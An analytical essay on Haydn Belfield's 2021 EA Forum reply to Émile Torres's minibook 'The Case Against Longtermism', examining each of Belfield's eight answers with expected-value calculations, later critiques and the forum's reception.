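# Haydn Belfield's Reply to Torres's "The Case Against Longtermism"

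## The two texts and what they dispute

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities. Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad define it roughly this way in *Essays on Longtermism*. A person can accept this modest definition and still think that other things matter just as much. Strong versions make the long-term future the overriding priority. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit lists the three parts of the usual case for the view: future people have moral worth, there could be very many of them, and what people do today can affect how well their lives go.

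In early 2021 the philosopher Phil Torres, now Émile P. Torres, self-published a minibook against longtermism, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"? The Case Against Longtermism*. Haydn Belfield replied on 8 March 2021 with *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, posted on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the ways to do the most good. Belfield granted much of what Torres had written about Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to start the study of existential risk. But Belfield argued that the criticism does not apply to newer versions of longtermism, above all the one in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

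An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count, even if billions of people lived under it. Bostrom and Ord disagree about what that potential is. In 2013 Bostrom wrote of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for "desirable future development". He ties that potential to technological maturity, his term for near-maximal economic productivity and control over nature. Ord writes of the destruction of humanity's potential but leaves open what people should do with it.

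Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. On this view, adding a happy person improves the world, and a future with trillions of happy people is better than an otherwise similar future with billions.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or buy a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would kall all 8 billion people alive. If each life counts as 1, the first option is worth 1,000 and the second is worth 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000. The second option has the higher expected value, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Now suppose that a trillion more people would live later if humanity survived. Counting them too raises the second option's value to about 1,008,000, and the people alive today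 account for less than one per cent of that. Much of what troubles Torres comes from counting these future people.

### What Torres argued

Torres had worked in the field of existential risk and written an introduction to it. *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, a review in the journal *Futures*, calls the book a scholarly study of dangers from supervolcanoes to artificial superintelligence. Torres had also spent a couple of months as a visitor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. They began a doctorate in philosophy at Leibniz University Hannover in 2020, according to the encyclopedia entry *Émile P. Torres*. Belfield was at CSER when he wrote the reply.

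The minibook's title borrows a phrase from Bostrom, who had described even the worst catastrophes of history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres announced the minibook to effective altruists in the forum post *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, where a reader called Alex HT quoted the minibook's central passage. In it, Torres argued that longtermism could have disastrous consequences if powerful politicians or even lone actors took it seriously, since "it has all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe".

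Alex HT could not follow Torres's argument, which seemed to be that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, are dangerous merely because they consider terrible options. Another reader, Tyle, offered a better interpretation, as Alex HT then acknowledged. On Tyle's reading, Torres feared that longtermism, or a future version of it held by people with different factual beliefs, could recommend genocide after weighing everything up. This makes the thesis partly a forecast, and one commenter asked Torres to estimate the probability that, within a century, somebody will kill a million or more people in a genocidal act and justify it substantially by longtermist ideas. The same commenter thought, with little confidence, that the remedy Torres proposed in the minibook was a return to lower levels of technology, perhaps pre-industrial ones.

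The announcement gave Torres's target as the "Bostrom / Toby Ord variety" of longtermism. Replying to Alex HT, Torres narrowed this to "Bostromism", the system of normative claims in Bostrom's work. Torres said it combined total utilitarianism with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transform human bodies and minds. Torres added that Bostromism had hugely influenced the leading longtermists of the day. Torres relies on this influence to extend the criticism from Bostrom to other longtermists, and Belfield disputes that step.

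The minibook's charge that longtermism is millennialist illustrates the difficulty. Torres meant that longtermists see the present world as full of suffering and death and expect a perfect world to replace it soon. Alex HT objected that longtermism doesn't involve these claims, even if some longtermists make them. Torres replied that transhumanists certainly regard the human condition as something to escape, citing Bostrom's essay "Letter from Utopia", and that transhumanism is integral to Bostromism, which is a version of longtermism. Even if all of this is right, it supports a conclusion about only that version. Someone who cares about the far future but doesn't want to upload their mind to a computer can accept the whole argument and carry on as before. Belfield doesn't address the millennialism charge, but he answers several others in this way.

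A reader fairly objected in the same thread that if most members of a movement share a belief, a critic may hold it against the movement whether or not the official doctrine includes it. Otherwise any movement could protect itself by leaving its most objectionable belief out of the definition. Alex HT partly agreed, and asked only that Torres make clear when the criticism moved from the philosophy to the people. Much of the later disagreement comes from this distinction. Belfield mostly asks what longtermism commits a person to, while Torres also asks what actual longtermists believe and what a powerful reader might do with their books.

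### The order of publication

Belfield's reply came before the writings for which Torres is best known. Torres published the minibook in early 2021, and Belfield answered it on 8 March. In July 2021 Torres made the case to a wider public in the magazine *Current Affairs*. The most famous version, the essay *Against longtermism*, appeared in the online magazine *Aeon* on 19 October 2021. In it, Torres described longtermism as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, responded to the two magazine pieces. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea*, which reproduces Balwit's text with Torres's comments between the paragraphs.

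The reply does not answer the Aeon essay, which appeared seven months later. Readers soon began to confuse which text it answered. In a MetaFilter discussion of the *Current Affairs* article, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), a commenter linked to the reply as having addressed many of Torres's qualms. In October 2021 a commenter under *Effective Altruism, Before the Memes Started* offered it as the response to "the longtermism article". On 21 October, two days after the Aeon essay came out, someone linked to it in a forum discussion of that essay. The confusion is understandable, because Torres repeated many charges from one text to the next and some of Belfield's answers still apply. But Belfield had not seen the later wording or evidence.

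Torres's use of the word "longtermist" also shifts between these texts. The minibook closes with the hope of helping to rehabilitate longtermism, while the Aeon essay is by "a former longtermist". In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres would accept the label, though not for the kind of longtermism that could supply reasons to bomb Germany, but also says that one should care about the long term without being a longtermist. Throughout, Torres seems to think that concern for future generations is right but that Bostrom's justification for it is wrong. *A Harmful Idea* also extends the criticism beyond Bostrom to recent publications by Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

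### What Belfield answered

Belfield's reply does not defend everyone whom Torres attacks. It never names Nick Beckstead, the philosopher whose doctoral dissertation supplied one of the minibook's most inflammatory quotations; a commenter brought up the passage. Belfield also does not defend most of what Bostrom wrote. He calls Bostrom a "groundbreaking visionary", but says that many of the criticisms of him "strike true" and that Bostrom has some unusual ethical views. He adds that Bostrom, in his early writing, was perhaps too fond of showing that an argument survives even on very conservative assumptions. He describes the minibook as insightful and thought-provoking, and also polemical.

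Belfield's main claim is that longtermist philosophers have acknowledged these limitations and restated their view so that it no longer needs the assumptions Torres objects to. Besides Ord, he mentions Greaves and MacAskill. Two ideas from this newer literature recur in his answers. The Long Reflection is a proposed period of safety in which humanity decides what to do with its future before taking irreversible steps. Differential technological development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

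Belfield arranges his answers under eight headings. The first four concern ethical assumptions, and the last four concern policies that Torres thinks longtermists would have to support. Belfield says he would not endorse any of them.

| Charge | What Belfield contests | What he concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Longtermism does not need it; Ord also draws on conservatism, virtue ethics and obligations to the past | Total utilitarianism strongly supports longtermism |
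| Simulated people | The argument works even if humanity stays on Earth and lasts only as long as an average mammalian species | It is unusual to hold that simulations would be moral agents, or that such a future is desirable |
| Tiny risk reductions | The risk is larger (Ord puts it at 1 in 6 this century), and good policy might cut it by 1–10% | Bostrom's early statement of the argument was very counterintuitive |
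| Transhumanism and technological maturity | Ord's definition and the Long Reflection leave humanity free to stay human and stay on Earth | Bostrom does find a transhumanist, spacefaring future desirable |
| Continued technology | Longtermists more commonly propose differential technological development | Natural risks are tiny beside human-made ones; one may question whether technology is unstoppable |
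| Surveillance | The main threats come from states and companies, so mass surveillance of individuals would cost more than it gains | Such surveillance would bring small benefits |
| Mass murder | The objection applies to all consequentialism, and longtermism need not be utilitarian | This second point removes only some of the objection's force |
| Giving to the rich | The ultimate beneficiaries are future generations, who have no vote and no voice | In practice longtermists might fund scientists and organisations in rich countries |

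Torres did not accept that Ord's version is an improvement. In a comment under *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, someone who appears to be Torres promised a peer-reviewed paper showing that Ord's view is worse than Bostrom's in several ways. If that is right, Belfield's main strategy fails, since nearly every answer under the first four headings relies on replacing Bostrom's view with Ord's or with some weaker premise.

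### How readers received the reply

Belfield found the minibook through a syllabus compiled by someone who posts as jtm. jtm had objections to the minibook's tone and arguments but had included it because it provoked important thoughts, and was glad that somebody had answered it in detail within 48 hours. jtm agreed with Belfield about total utilitarianism, differential technological development and the Long Reflection, but thought his answers on tiny risk reductions and on giving to the rich needed more work.

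Many other comments debated whether to engage with Torres at all. Some participants thought neither a syllabus nor a forum post should do so, because of the minibook's language and Torres's conduct towards people in the field. Michael Plant replied that an argument can be worth engaging with whatever the motive behind it, at least when other people take it seriously. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-director of CSER, admired Belfield's charity but worried that too much of it would legitimise a hostile style of debate. He agreed with Torres that a mostly elite group from rich countries should not be the only people thinking about the long-term future. On 12 May 2021 the forum's moderators banned Torres for a year, citing rude comments and a pattern of antagonistic behaviour, and said the ban had nothing to do with Torres's academic work.

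Belfield repeated in the comments on 8 March that longtermism, like antiracism or feminism, opposes an unjust power structure. The next day he said he would rank climate change and nuclear war higher among the existential risks than Ord does, and mentioned a draft book chapter on the subject. In January 2022 a reader asked whether the chapter was available but got no reply.

At least ten later forum posts and comments link to the reply, including two newsletters from spring 2021 and several comments in arguments about Torres's newer articles. The latest link is from March 2026, in David Thorstad's *Getting it right (Part 4: Criticism)* (2026). Thorstad, himself a critic of effective altruism, praises effective altruists for engaging with their critics because he thinks groups reason better when people with different opinions can disagree in public. He gives three links under Torres's name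 as examples of such engagement but doesn't discuss whether the answers in them succeed.

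## What longtermism has to assume

Belfield answers the first four charges with the same argument:

1. Torres's objection works only against people who accept a certain assumption, A.
2. A person can be a longtermist without accepting A.
3. So the objection does not refute longtermism.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is fairly weak. Torres mostly attacks the strong version of longtermism, so if dropping A leaves only the modest version, the argument weakens Torres's case less than Belfield suggests. A longtermist who drops A as a premise may also need it again when deciding what to do.

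### Total utilitarianism

Belfield replaces total utilitarianism with other reasons to care about humanity's survival, which Ord sets out in *The Precipice*. One draws on the conservative Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. People today inherited their knowledge and institutions from ancestors they cannot benefit in return, but they can pass the inheritance on. Ord also argues from virtue, treating humanity as a single, rather adolescent person whose power has grown faster than its prudence and patience. That is a defect of character even if nobody adds up the wellbeing at stake. Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, also cites a paper by Stefan Riedener that approaches existential risk from the perspective of Thomist Christianity.

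These are good reasons for a modest longtermism, but not for the strong version, because they don't grow with the number of future people. A debt to one's ancestors is equally binding whether a billion or a hundred trillion descendants follow. Even if we have such a duty, it doesn't follow that it comes before everything else we could do. Ord writes that "there is already a strong moral case" for dealing with existential risk without longtermism. So a person can accept all his other arguments for doing so and still not be a longtermist.

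A commenter under Balwit's post suggested how a person who doesn't believe in total utilitarianism could still arrive at strong longtermism. Someone who is unsure which ethical theory is right, and thinks total utilitarianism is possible, may end up acting on it because so much more is at stake if it is true. Total utilitarianism would still supply nearly all the force of this argument.

Torres makes a related point in *A Harmful Idea*, arguing that total utilitarianism underlies most of Greaves and MacAskill's paper "The Case for Strong Longtermism". Torres quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who said that the case for the long-term future is simplest for hedonistic total utilitarians. Contractualists in the style of T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably object to a principle, and people who never exist can't object to anything. Torres thinks that view gives longtermism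 little support. Torres is right that Greaves and MacAskill's first defence of strong longtermism is total utilitarian, but they later relax their assumptions and call their conclusion "at least fairly robust" to other views about value.

Balwit accuses Torres of hiding such qualifications by cutting quotations short. Torres quotes Bostrom's advice to make the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but omits the opening words of his sentence, "For standard utilitarians". Torres replied that the target was the view Bostrom describes, whether or not Bostrom holds it. That is a legitimate target, but it doesn't excuse the cut, since the missing words limit the advice to one school of ethics. The full sentence would have helped Torres, because it means that anyone who isn't a standard utilitarian needs a separate argument for giving existential risk the same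 priority.

Balwit's other example comes from Bostrom's "The Future of Humanity". Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable catastrophe as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, which Torres omits, Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps regard both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answers that the phrase makes virtually no difference in Bostrom's system. Both have a point. The omission makes Bostrom look more callous than he was, but a donor who followed his ranking of catastrophes would spend the same way with or without the omitted sentence.

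### Simulated people

Torres complains that longtermists skew the comparison in their favor by counting enormous numbers of simulated people. *A Harmful Idea* gives Bostrom's figure for future simulated minds as 10^58, and Greaves and MacAskill's figure for digital people in the Milky Way as 10^45. Belfield answers that even if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted as long as an average mammal species, there would still be "trillions of future individuals".

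The United Nations estimates that about 130 million babies are born each year. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for perhaps 200,000, which leaves 800,000. (Balwit, citing a 2011 paper by Barnosky and colleagues, puts the remainder at hundreds of thousands of years.) Multiplying 130 million by 800,000 gives about 10^14, or a hundred trillion people. If births fell to a tenth of today's number for the whole period, there would still be ten trillion. The most restricted estimate in the 2021 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper is also 10^14.

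So Belfield is right, and dropping the simulations also removes Bostrom's most notorious conclusion, which Torres quotes in the Aeon essay. Bostrom considers reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" worth far more than a billion human lives. If there are 10^14 future people, the same reduction is worth about a millionth of one life.

A person who maximises expected value can't simply choose the conservative number. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a future with 10^45 digital people, she must add 10^36 people to the sum, which makes the 10^14 ordinary humans negligible. To exclude the digital people, she has to give them a probability of zero or limit her use of expected value. Torres thinks the calculation should use infinity, because some physicists have speculated that a civilisation could escape the heat death of the universe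 by tunnelling into a neighbouring one. Belfield shows that a longtermist need not believe in digital people, but he doesn't show how one who applies expected value without limits can ignore them.

### Tiny probabilities

With 10^14 future people, reducing the risk by even one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, saves a million lives in expectation. Torres denies that lowering a risk from 0.001% to 0.0001% is the same as saving thousands of people. This example doesn't depend on future people. If the risk is that everyone dies, the reduction saves about 72,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. Anyone who rejects the comparison is therefore rejecting expected value, at least for small probabilities.

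Belfield responds with larger numbers, using Ord's 1-in-6 risk and a cut of 1–10% from policies such as robust arms control. jtm, who compiled the syllabus, replied that this confuses the total risk this century, the effect of a big policy change, and the effect of something that effective altruists could actually do. With $50 million, they might be able to raise the chance of an arms-control regime by 1–5%, but they could not buy the regime itself.

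jtm didn't finish the calculation. The result depends on whether Belfield's "1–10%" means percentage points or a share of Ord's 1 in 6. All the figures below are in percentage points of existential risk.

| Meaning of "1–10%" | Effect of the regime | Effect of $50 million | Effect per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1 to 10 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.002 to 0.1 |
| Share of the 1-in-6 risk | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.0017 to 0.083 | 0.00033 to 0.017 |

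jtm's test was whether $10 million reduces risk by much more than 0.001 points. If it doesn't, longtermists are committed to the trade-off that Torres describes, although jtm added that this may still be a reasonable position. On the first reading even the lowest figure passes the threshold, though only by a factor of two. On the second, the range runs from a third of the threshold to seventeen times it. An ambiguity in one phrase is enough to change the answer, and the 1–5% was only an illustration to begin with. Vaden Masrani had complained in 2020, about an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, that "fiddling with the numbers" in this way could defund any charitable cause whatsoever.

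Belfield's answer also has the odd effect of making longtermism unnecessary, if his numbers are even roughly right. On the lowest figure in the table, and assuming again that the catastrophe would kill everyone, $10 million saves about 26,000 people now alive, in expectation, at less than $400 each. The best malaria charities need several thousand dollars to save a life. On these numbers, even a person who cares nothing for future generations should fund arms control. Balwit mentions that some people argue for reducing existential risk on these grounds.

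Counting future people changes the conclusion only when the effects are much smaller. In their 2021 paper, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on the risks from artificial intelligence would lower existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth of jtm's threshold. If we count only people now alive, saving a life this way costs about $12,500, which is worse than the malaria charities. If we count 10^14 future people, it costs one dollar. So this leading defence of strong longtermism still relies on small probabilities, and Torres's objection to them still applies.

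Belfield also mentions that philosophers have proposed answers to "Pascal's mugging", the puzzle in which a stranger promises such a vast reward that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. He doesn't discuss any of them. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh such chances has at least one of three unattractive features: it recommends giving up a certain good for a minuscule chance of a huge one, it recommends passing up enormous gains to avoid a minuscule extra risk, or it allows that A is better than B and B better than C while A is not better than C.

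Ord's high estimate of the risk creates a different problem, which David Thorstad describes in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If humanity faces a 1-in-6 risk in every century, it can expect to survive only five more centuries. At the present birth rate, that means about 65 billion future people, less than a thousandth of the 10^14 above. Eliminating this century's risk would add just one century to the expected total. Belfield therefore needs the risk to be high now, so that his argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, and low later, so that trillions of people can be expected to live. Both can be true only if the risk falls steeply once humanity gets through the next century or so. Ord believes it will, provided humanity acts well, but Belfield gives no arguments for this and Thorstad finds the existing ones weak.

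### A posthuman future

Torres says that Bostrom builds transhumanism and space settlement into the definition of existential risk. Belfield answers that Ord has changed the definition. The change in wording is small. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes both definitions. In 2002 Bostrom wrote of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord writes of "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

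They differ over what would count as losing that potential. For Bostrom, a humanity that survives but permanently stops short of technological maturity has suffered an existential catastrophe. Ord sets no such target and leaves the question of what humanity should become to be settled during the Long Reflection. Its supporters would put off transhumanist enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it is over. Ord doesn't exclude posthumans, however. In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that his focus on humanity still leaves room for the value of "successors to Homo sapiens".

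Torres gives a good test case for Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Suppose people decide against more advanced technology and live for the rest of Earth's history in small green communities, where everyone is friendly, owns a kitten and watches the sunset. Bostrom's definition puts this in the same category as a nuclear war that starves billions. It is hard to disagree with Torres that the definition is flawed.

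Ord's definition does better because it takes into account how these people came to live as they do and whether they can still change their minds. They have kept their potential if they could take up research again in any century, but not if they have lost that ability for good, however happy they are. Belfield says that if humanity chose to stay human and stay on Earth after a Long Reflection, longtermists would not "necessarily" see this as destroying its potential.

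The word "necessarily" is needed because Ord also writes that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Balwit emphasizes "forever" and reads Ord as wanting to stop anyone from taking the choice away from later generations. But "squander" implies that people waste something of their own. If the kitten owners freely renew their decision in every generation, nobody has taken anything from them, and Ord's remark still implies that they may have wasted most of what they had.

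Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses the distinction between defining a catastrophe *ex ante*, by the prospects at the time, and *ex post*, by how things turn out. The green communities never suffer a catastrophe *ex ante*, since their options stay open throughout, but they may have suffered one *ex post*, even if it didn't happen on any particular day. Belfield's answer depends on the *ex ante* definition, while Ord's remark fits the *ex post* definition better.

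Torres calls the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across. Balwit concedes that it is an idealisation and may never happen, but rightly takes it as evidence that Ord doesn't want to dictate the future. If it never happens, nobody will have settled what humanity's potential is for, and people who work on existential risk will have to rely on their own ideas about which futures to protect. Bostrom's and Ord's enthusiasm for space and enhancement would then matter again, however much the definition leaves open.

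Torres promised a paper that would show Ord's view to be worse than Bostrom's, but it is unclear whether it ever appeared. Posting on the forum as philosophytorres, Torres mentioned one paper published in the journal *Inquiry* and another still "forthcoming", which may be the promised one. Judging by the kitten case, Ord's view is better than Bostrom's, though less permissive than Belfield makes it out to be.

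### The doctrine and the movement

Belfield's answers all concern what a longtermist must believe. In the discussion under *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, the reader who thought that a movement is responsible for its members' beliefs compared the opposite policy to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one whenever it is attacked. It would be unfair to accuse Belfield of this, because he openly gives up the bold claims, but the objection does limit how far he can defend longtermists who still make them.

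How much it limits him depends on how many do, and neither side has figures. Judging from experience, Balwit calls transhumanism a fringe view among longtermists and says the movement includes libertarians and leftists, Christians and deontologists. A commenter under Balwit's post thought that most longtermists prioritize preventing extinction, and that their most popular arguments appeal to the value of lives that would otherwise never begin. If so, many of the objections to total utilitarianism apply to most longtermists, even those who reject the label. Another commenter replied that this is largely irrelevant to whether longtermism is true. Both can be right, since the first commenter was describing what most longtermists believe.

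Torres later concentrated on the movement. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru treat longtermism as one of a family of connected ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. On this approach, if the people who hold these beliefs share a history and a picture of the future, it matters little that someone could in principle accept longtermism without transhumanism.

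Ozy Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not special and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. The acronym helps outsiders, who would find the quarrel baffling without knowing these shared assumptions. But Brennan objects that Torres infers from the assumptions shared in a conversation that every participant holds the same beliefs. Plenty of effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. This is a fair criticism of any argument that condemns people for their associations, but Torres can still criticise those who do hold the whole set of beliefs.

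Brennan also says that when members' theories lead to alarming conclusions, they talk of "getting off the crazy train". They stop following the argument at some point because they think a mistake in their reasoning is more likely than a monstrous conclusion being true. Belfield defends longtermism by pointing out that the doctrine requires less than some of its members believe, whereas Brennan's defence is that members do less than their arguments would recommend. Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to stop, and that everyone wants to change the subject when asked how they chose theirs. The worry in the minibook was about a politician or a lone actor who takes the argument seriously and follows it to its conclusion.

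## Whether longtermism would require dangerous technology, surveillance or mass killing

### Continued technology

Torres calls it "nuts" that longtermists want to keep developing technology when they think technology causes most of the risk. Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his 1-in-6 total. So it would be absurd to build more dangerous machines to protect against asteroids. Some protections are also dangerous themselves. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

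Belfield grants the point about natural risks, but says longtermists more commonly propose differential technological development, which doesn't require enthusiasm for technology in general. Balwit gives examples from biology in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. Longtermists want to speed up the development of flexible vaccines and systems for detecting new pathogens, and to prevent "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens deadlier or more infectious. The order in which these technologies arrive matters even if they will all arrive eventually, because people who already have the vaccines are more likely to survive the pathogens.

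Belfield assumes that it would be hard or impossible to stop technological progress overall. He concedes that one may reasonably question this, especially the strong claim that people will invent whatever can be invented. The assumption is in slight tension with his policy of slowing down dangerous technologies, which requires some control over what people invent, but the two are compatible because banning one kind of experiment is much easier than halting research everywhere. The policy is harder to carry out when the same knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses, as when understanding how a virus spreads helps people design both vaccines and weapons.

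Torres's stronger argument, in the Aeon essay, is that longtermism defeats itself. Longtermists want humanity to fulfil its potential, including technological maturity and the settlement of space, which requires ever more powerful technology. Humanity would need such technology to escape the Earth before the Sun sterilises it in about a billion years, but Torres thinks technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" before then. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres put the present risk at perhaps 15 to 25 per cent per century and expected it to grow. Superintelligent AI is the most striking case. As Torres reports in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Ord gives it a 1-in-10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, yet Bostrom expects a friendly superintelligence to virtually eliminate the natural risks and reduce many of the others.

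Belfield's reply answers much of this argument, because Ord's definition of existential risk doesn't make technological maturity the goal. Even Bostrom's definition gives no reason to hurry. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in settling space if this lowered existential risk by one percentage point. Ord's figures lead to a similar conclusion. If humanity stopped developing dangerous technologies for a thousand years, it would face a natural risk of about 0.1 percentage points, so the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced human-made risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

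The reply is less successful against the case for permanently stopping technological development. In an earlier paper, which readers discuss under *Is existential risk a useless category?*, Torres imagines that technology advances for another decade and then stops permanently. Eight billion people live to 95, with more opportunities than ever, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. At Ord's natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about a million years, long enough for roughly 84 trillion people to live. A longtermist satisfied with that number needs no further technology, but one who hopes for 10^45 people must develop it at some point, and Belfield can then offer only a safer order in which to do so.

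Torres's charge also concerns what longtermists do. According to Balwit, many of them would slow technology down if they could, but calling for a halt would probably lose them the chance to make it safer. She mentions their work with the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. If this work mainly helps the companies go faster, longtermists are defeating their own purpose. That would be a good reason to change the strategy, though not to stop caring about the long-term future. Derek Parfit similarly argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a moral theory can be true even if people who try to follow it do worse by its own standards.

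### Surveillance

Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and grey balls, which are mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

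Bostrom's best-known black ball is "easy nukes", a scenario in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from things in an ordinary kitchen. It was lucky that real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" as a possible response to such a scenario. Everybody would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would search the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers would follow up the alarms. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he warns that merely having such a system ready creates a risk of tyranny.

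Belfield objects that Bostrom worries about the wrong people. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change have come largely from state militaries and large companies, and Belfield expects the same of new biotechnologies and AI. He therefore argues that surveillance of every individual would bring only small benefits and fail a cost-benefit test. This is a sensible reason to concentrate on states and companies, but Bostrom's paper also covers dangerous technologies that states would be tempted to use, such as a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first. For these he proposes stronger global governance.

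The premise that individuals matter much less has also become harder to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by some thirty governments, says that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also says it is difficult to judge how much material obstacles still hinder novices.

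Even if Belfield is right about who causes most of the risk, a benefit he would call small can still have enormous expected value. With 10^14 future people, surveillance that lowered existential risk by one in a million would save 100 million lives in expectation. Most people would find it hard to weigh their privacy against that. Belfield's cost-benefit test can rule out such surveillance only if it limits these calculations or counts an equally large harm on the other side.

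One plausible harm of universal surveillance is that it could make a worldwide tyranny permanent, as in one of Balwit's examples. If it adds more than a one-in-a-million chance of this, it does more harm than good even by longtermist standards. This is a better argument against universal surveillance than the one Belfield gives, and it works whether the danger comes from individuals or from states. Balwit wrote a section on surveillance and pre-emptive war but cut it for length.

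Belfield calls the case in which "anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon" contrived. He promises to discuss under the next charge whether longtermists would have to restrict liberty in that case, but there he discusses killing and doesn't return to surveillance. He could have answered easily, because the case isn't a problem for longtermists in particular. If one person in ten million used such a weapon, there would be 800 nuclear explosions, and even someone who cared only about people now alive would accept severe restrictions to prevent them.

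### The president and Germany

Torres's gravest charge relies on an example by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). In the example, the head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity with it. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. A president persuaded by Bostrom's argument may calculate that it is worth killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

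This result also follows from Belfield's smaller numbers. With 10^14 future people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives, while Germany has about 83 million inhabitants. The attack would therefore save about 17 million more lives in expectation than it took, even though the 10^14 figure includes no simulated people. The table gives the chance of extinction above which killing the Germans would save more lives than it took, if the attack had no other effects.

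| People who count in the sum | Chance of extinction above which the attack "pays" |
|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion now alive | about 1 in 100 |
| 10^14 future people | about 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10^45 future people, mostly digital | about 1 in 10^37 |

Häggström himself, quoted at length in *Is existential risk a useless category?*, suggests that destroying Germany would also raise the risk of extinction through global nuclear war by more than one in a million, which would reverse the answer. With 10^14 future people, an added risk of about 1 in 6 million is enough to cancel the margin of 17 million lives. If the attack adds ten in a million, the expected loss from the added risk is a billion lives. It is hard to believe that a full-scale nuclear assault in the middle of Europe would add less than 1 in 6 million, so a longtermist president who calculates properly will not attack Germany.

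According to Alex HT's summary in *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, Torres had already conceded in the minibook that a longtermist could refuse on these grounds, but denied that this avoids the problem. Torres later explained why in the argument with Balwit about rich and poor countries, saying that a theory that recommends killing babies has gone seriously wrong, even if there happen to be practical reasons not to kill any. The same standard seems fair here. The calculation favours sparing the Germans only because their deaths might start a wider war. If the president could kill them with something that looked like a natural epidemic, the risk of war would mostly disappear and the calculation might again favour killing them.

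### Is it only the old objection to consequentialism?

Belfield answers that this is a classic objection to all forms of consequentialism. He compares it to the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by causing the death of another, and to the Colosseum objection, in which the pleasure of a large enough crowd outweighs the agony of the victim. A commenter under *Is existential risk a useless category?* agreed that such trades don't require Bostrom's enormous numbers, and mentioned torture and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the commenter added that people who defend those attacks usually say the bombings saved other people who were already alive, whereas the president mostly sacrifices living people so that additional people can exist later.

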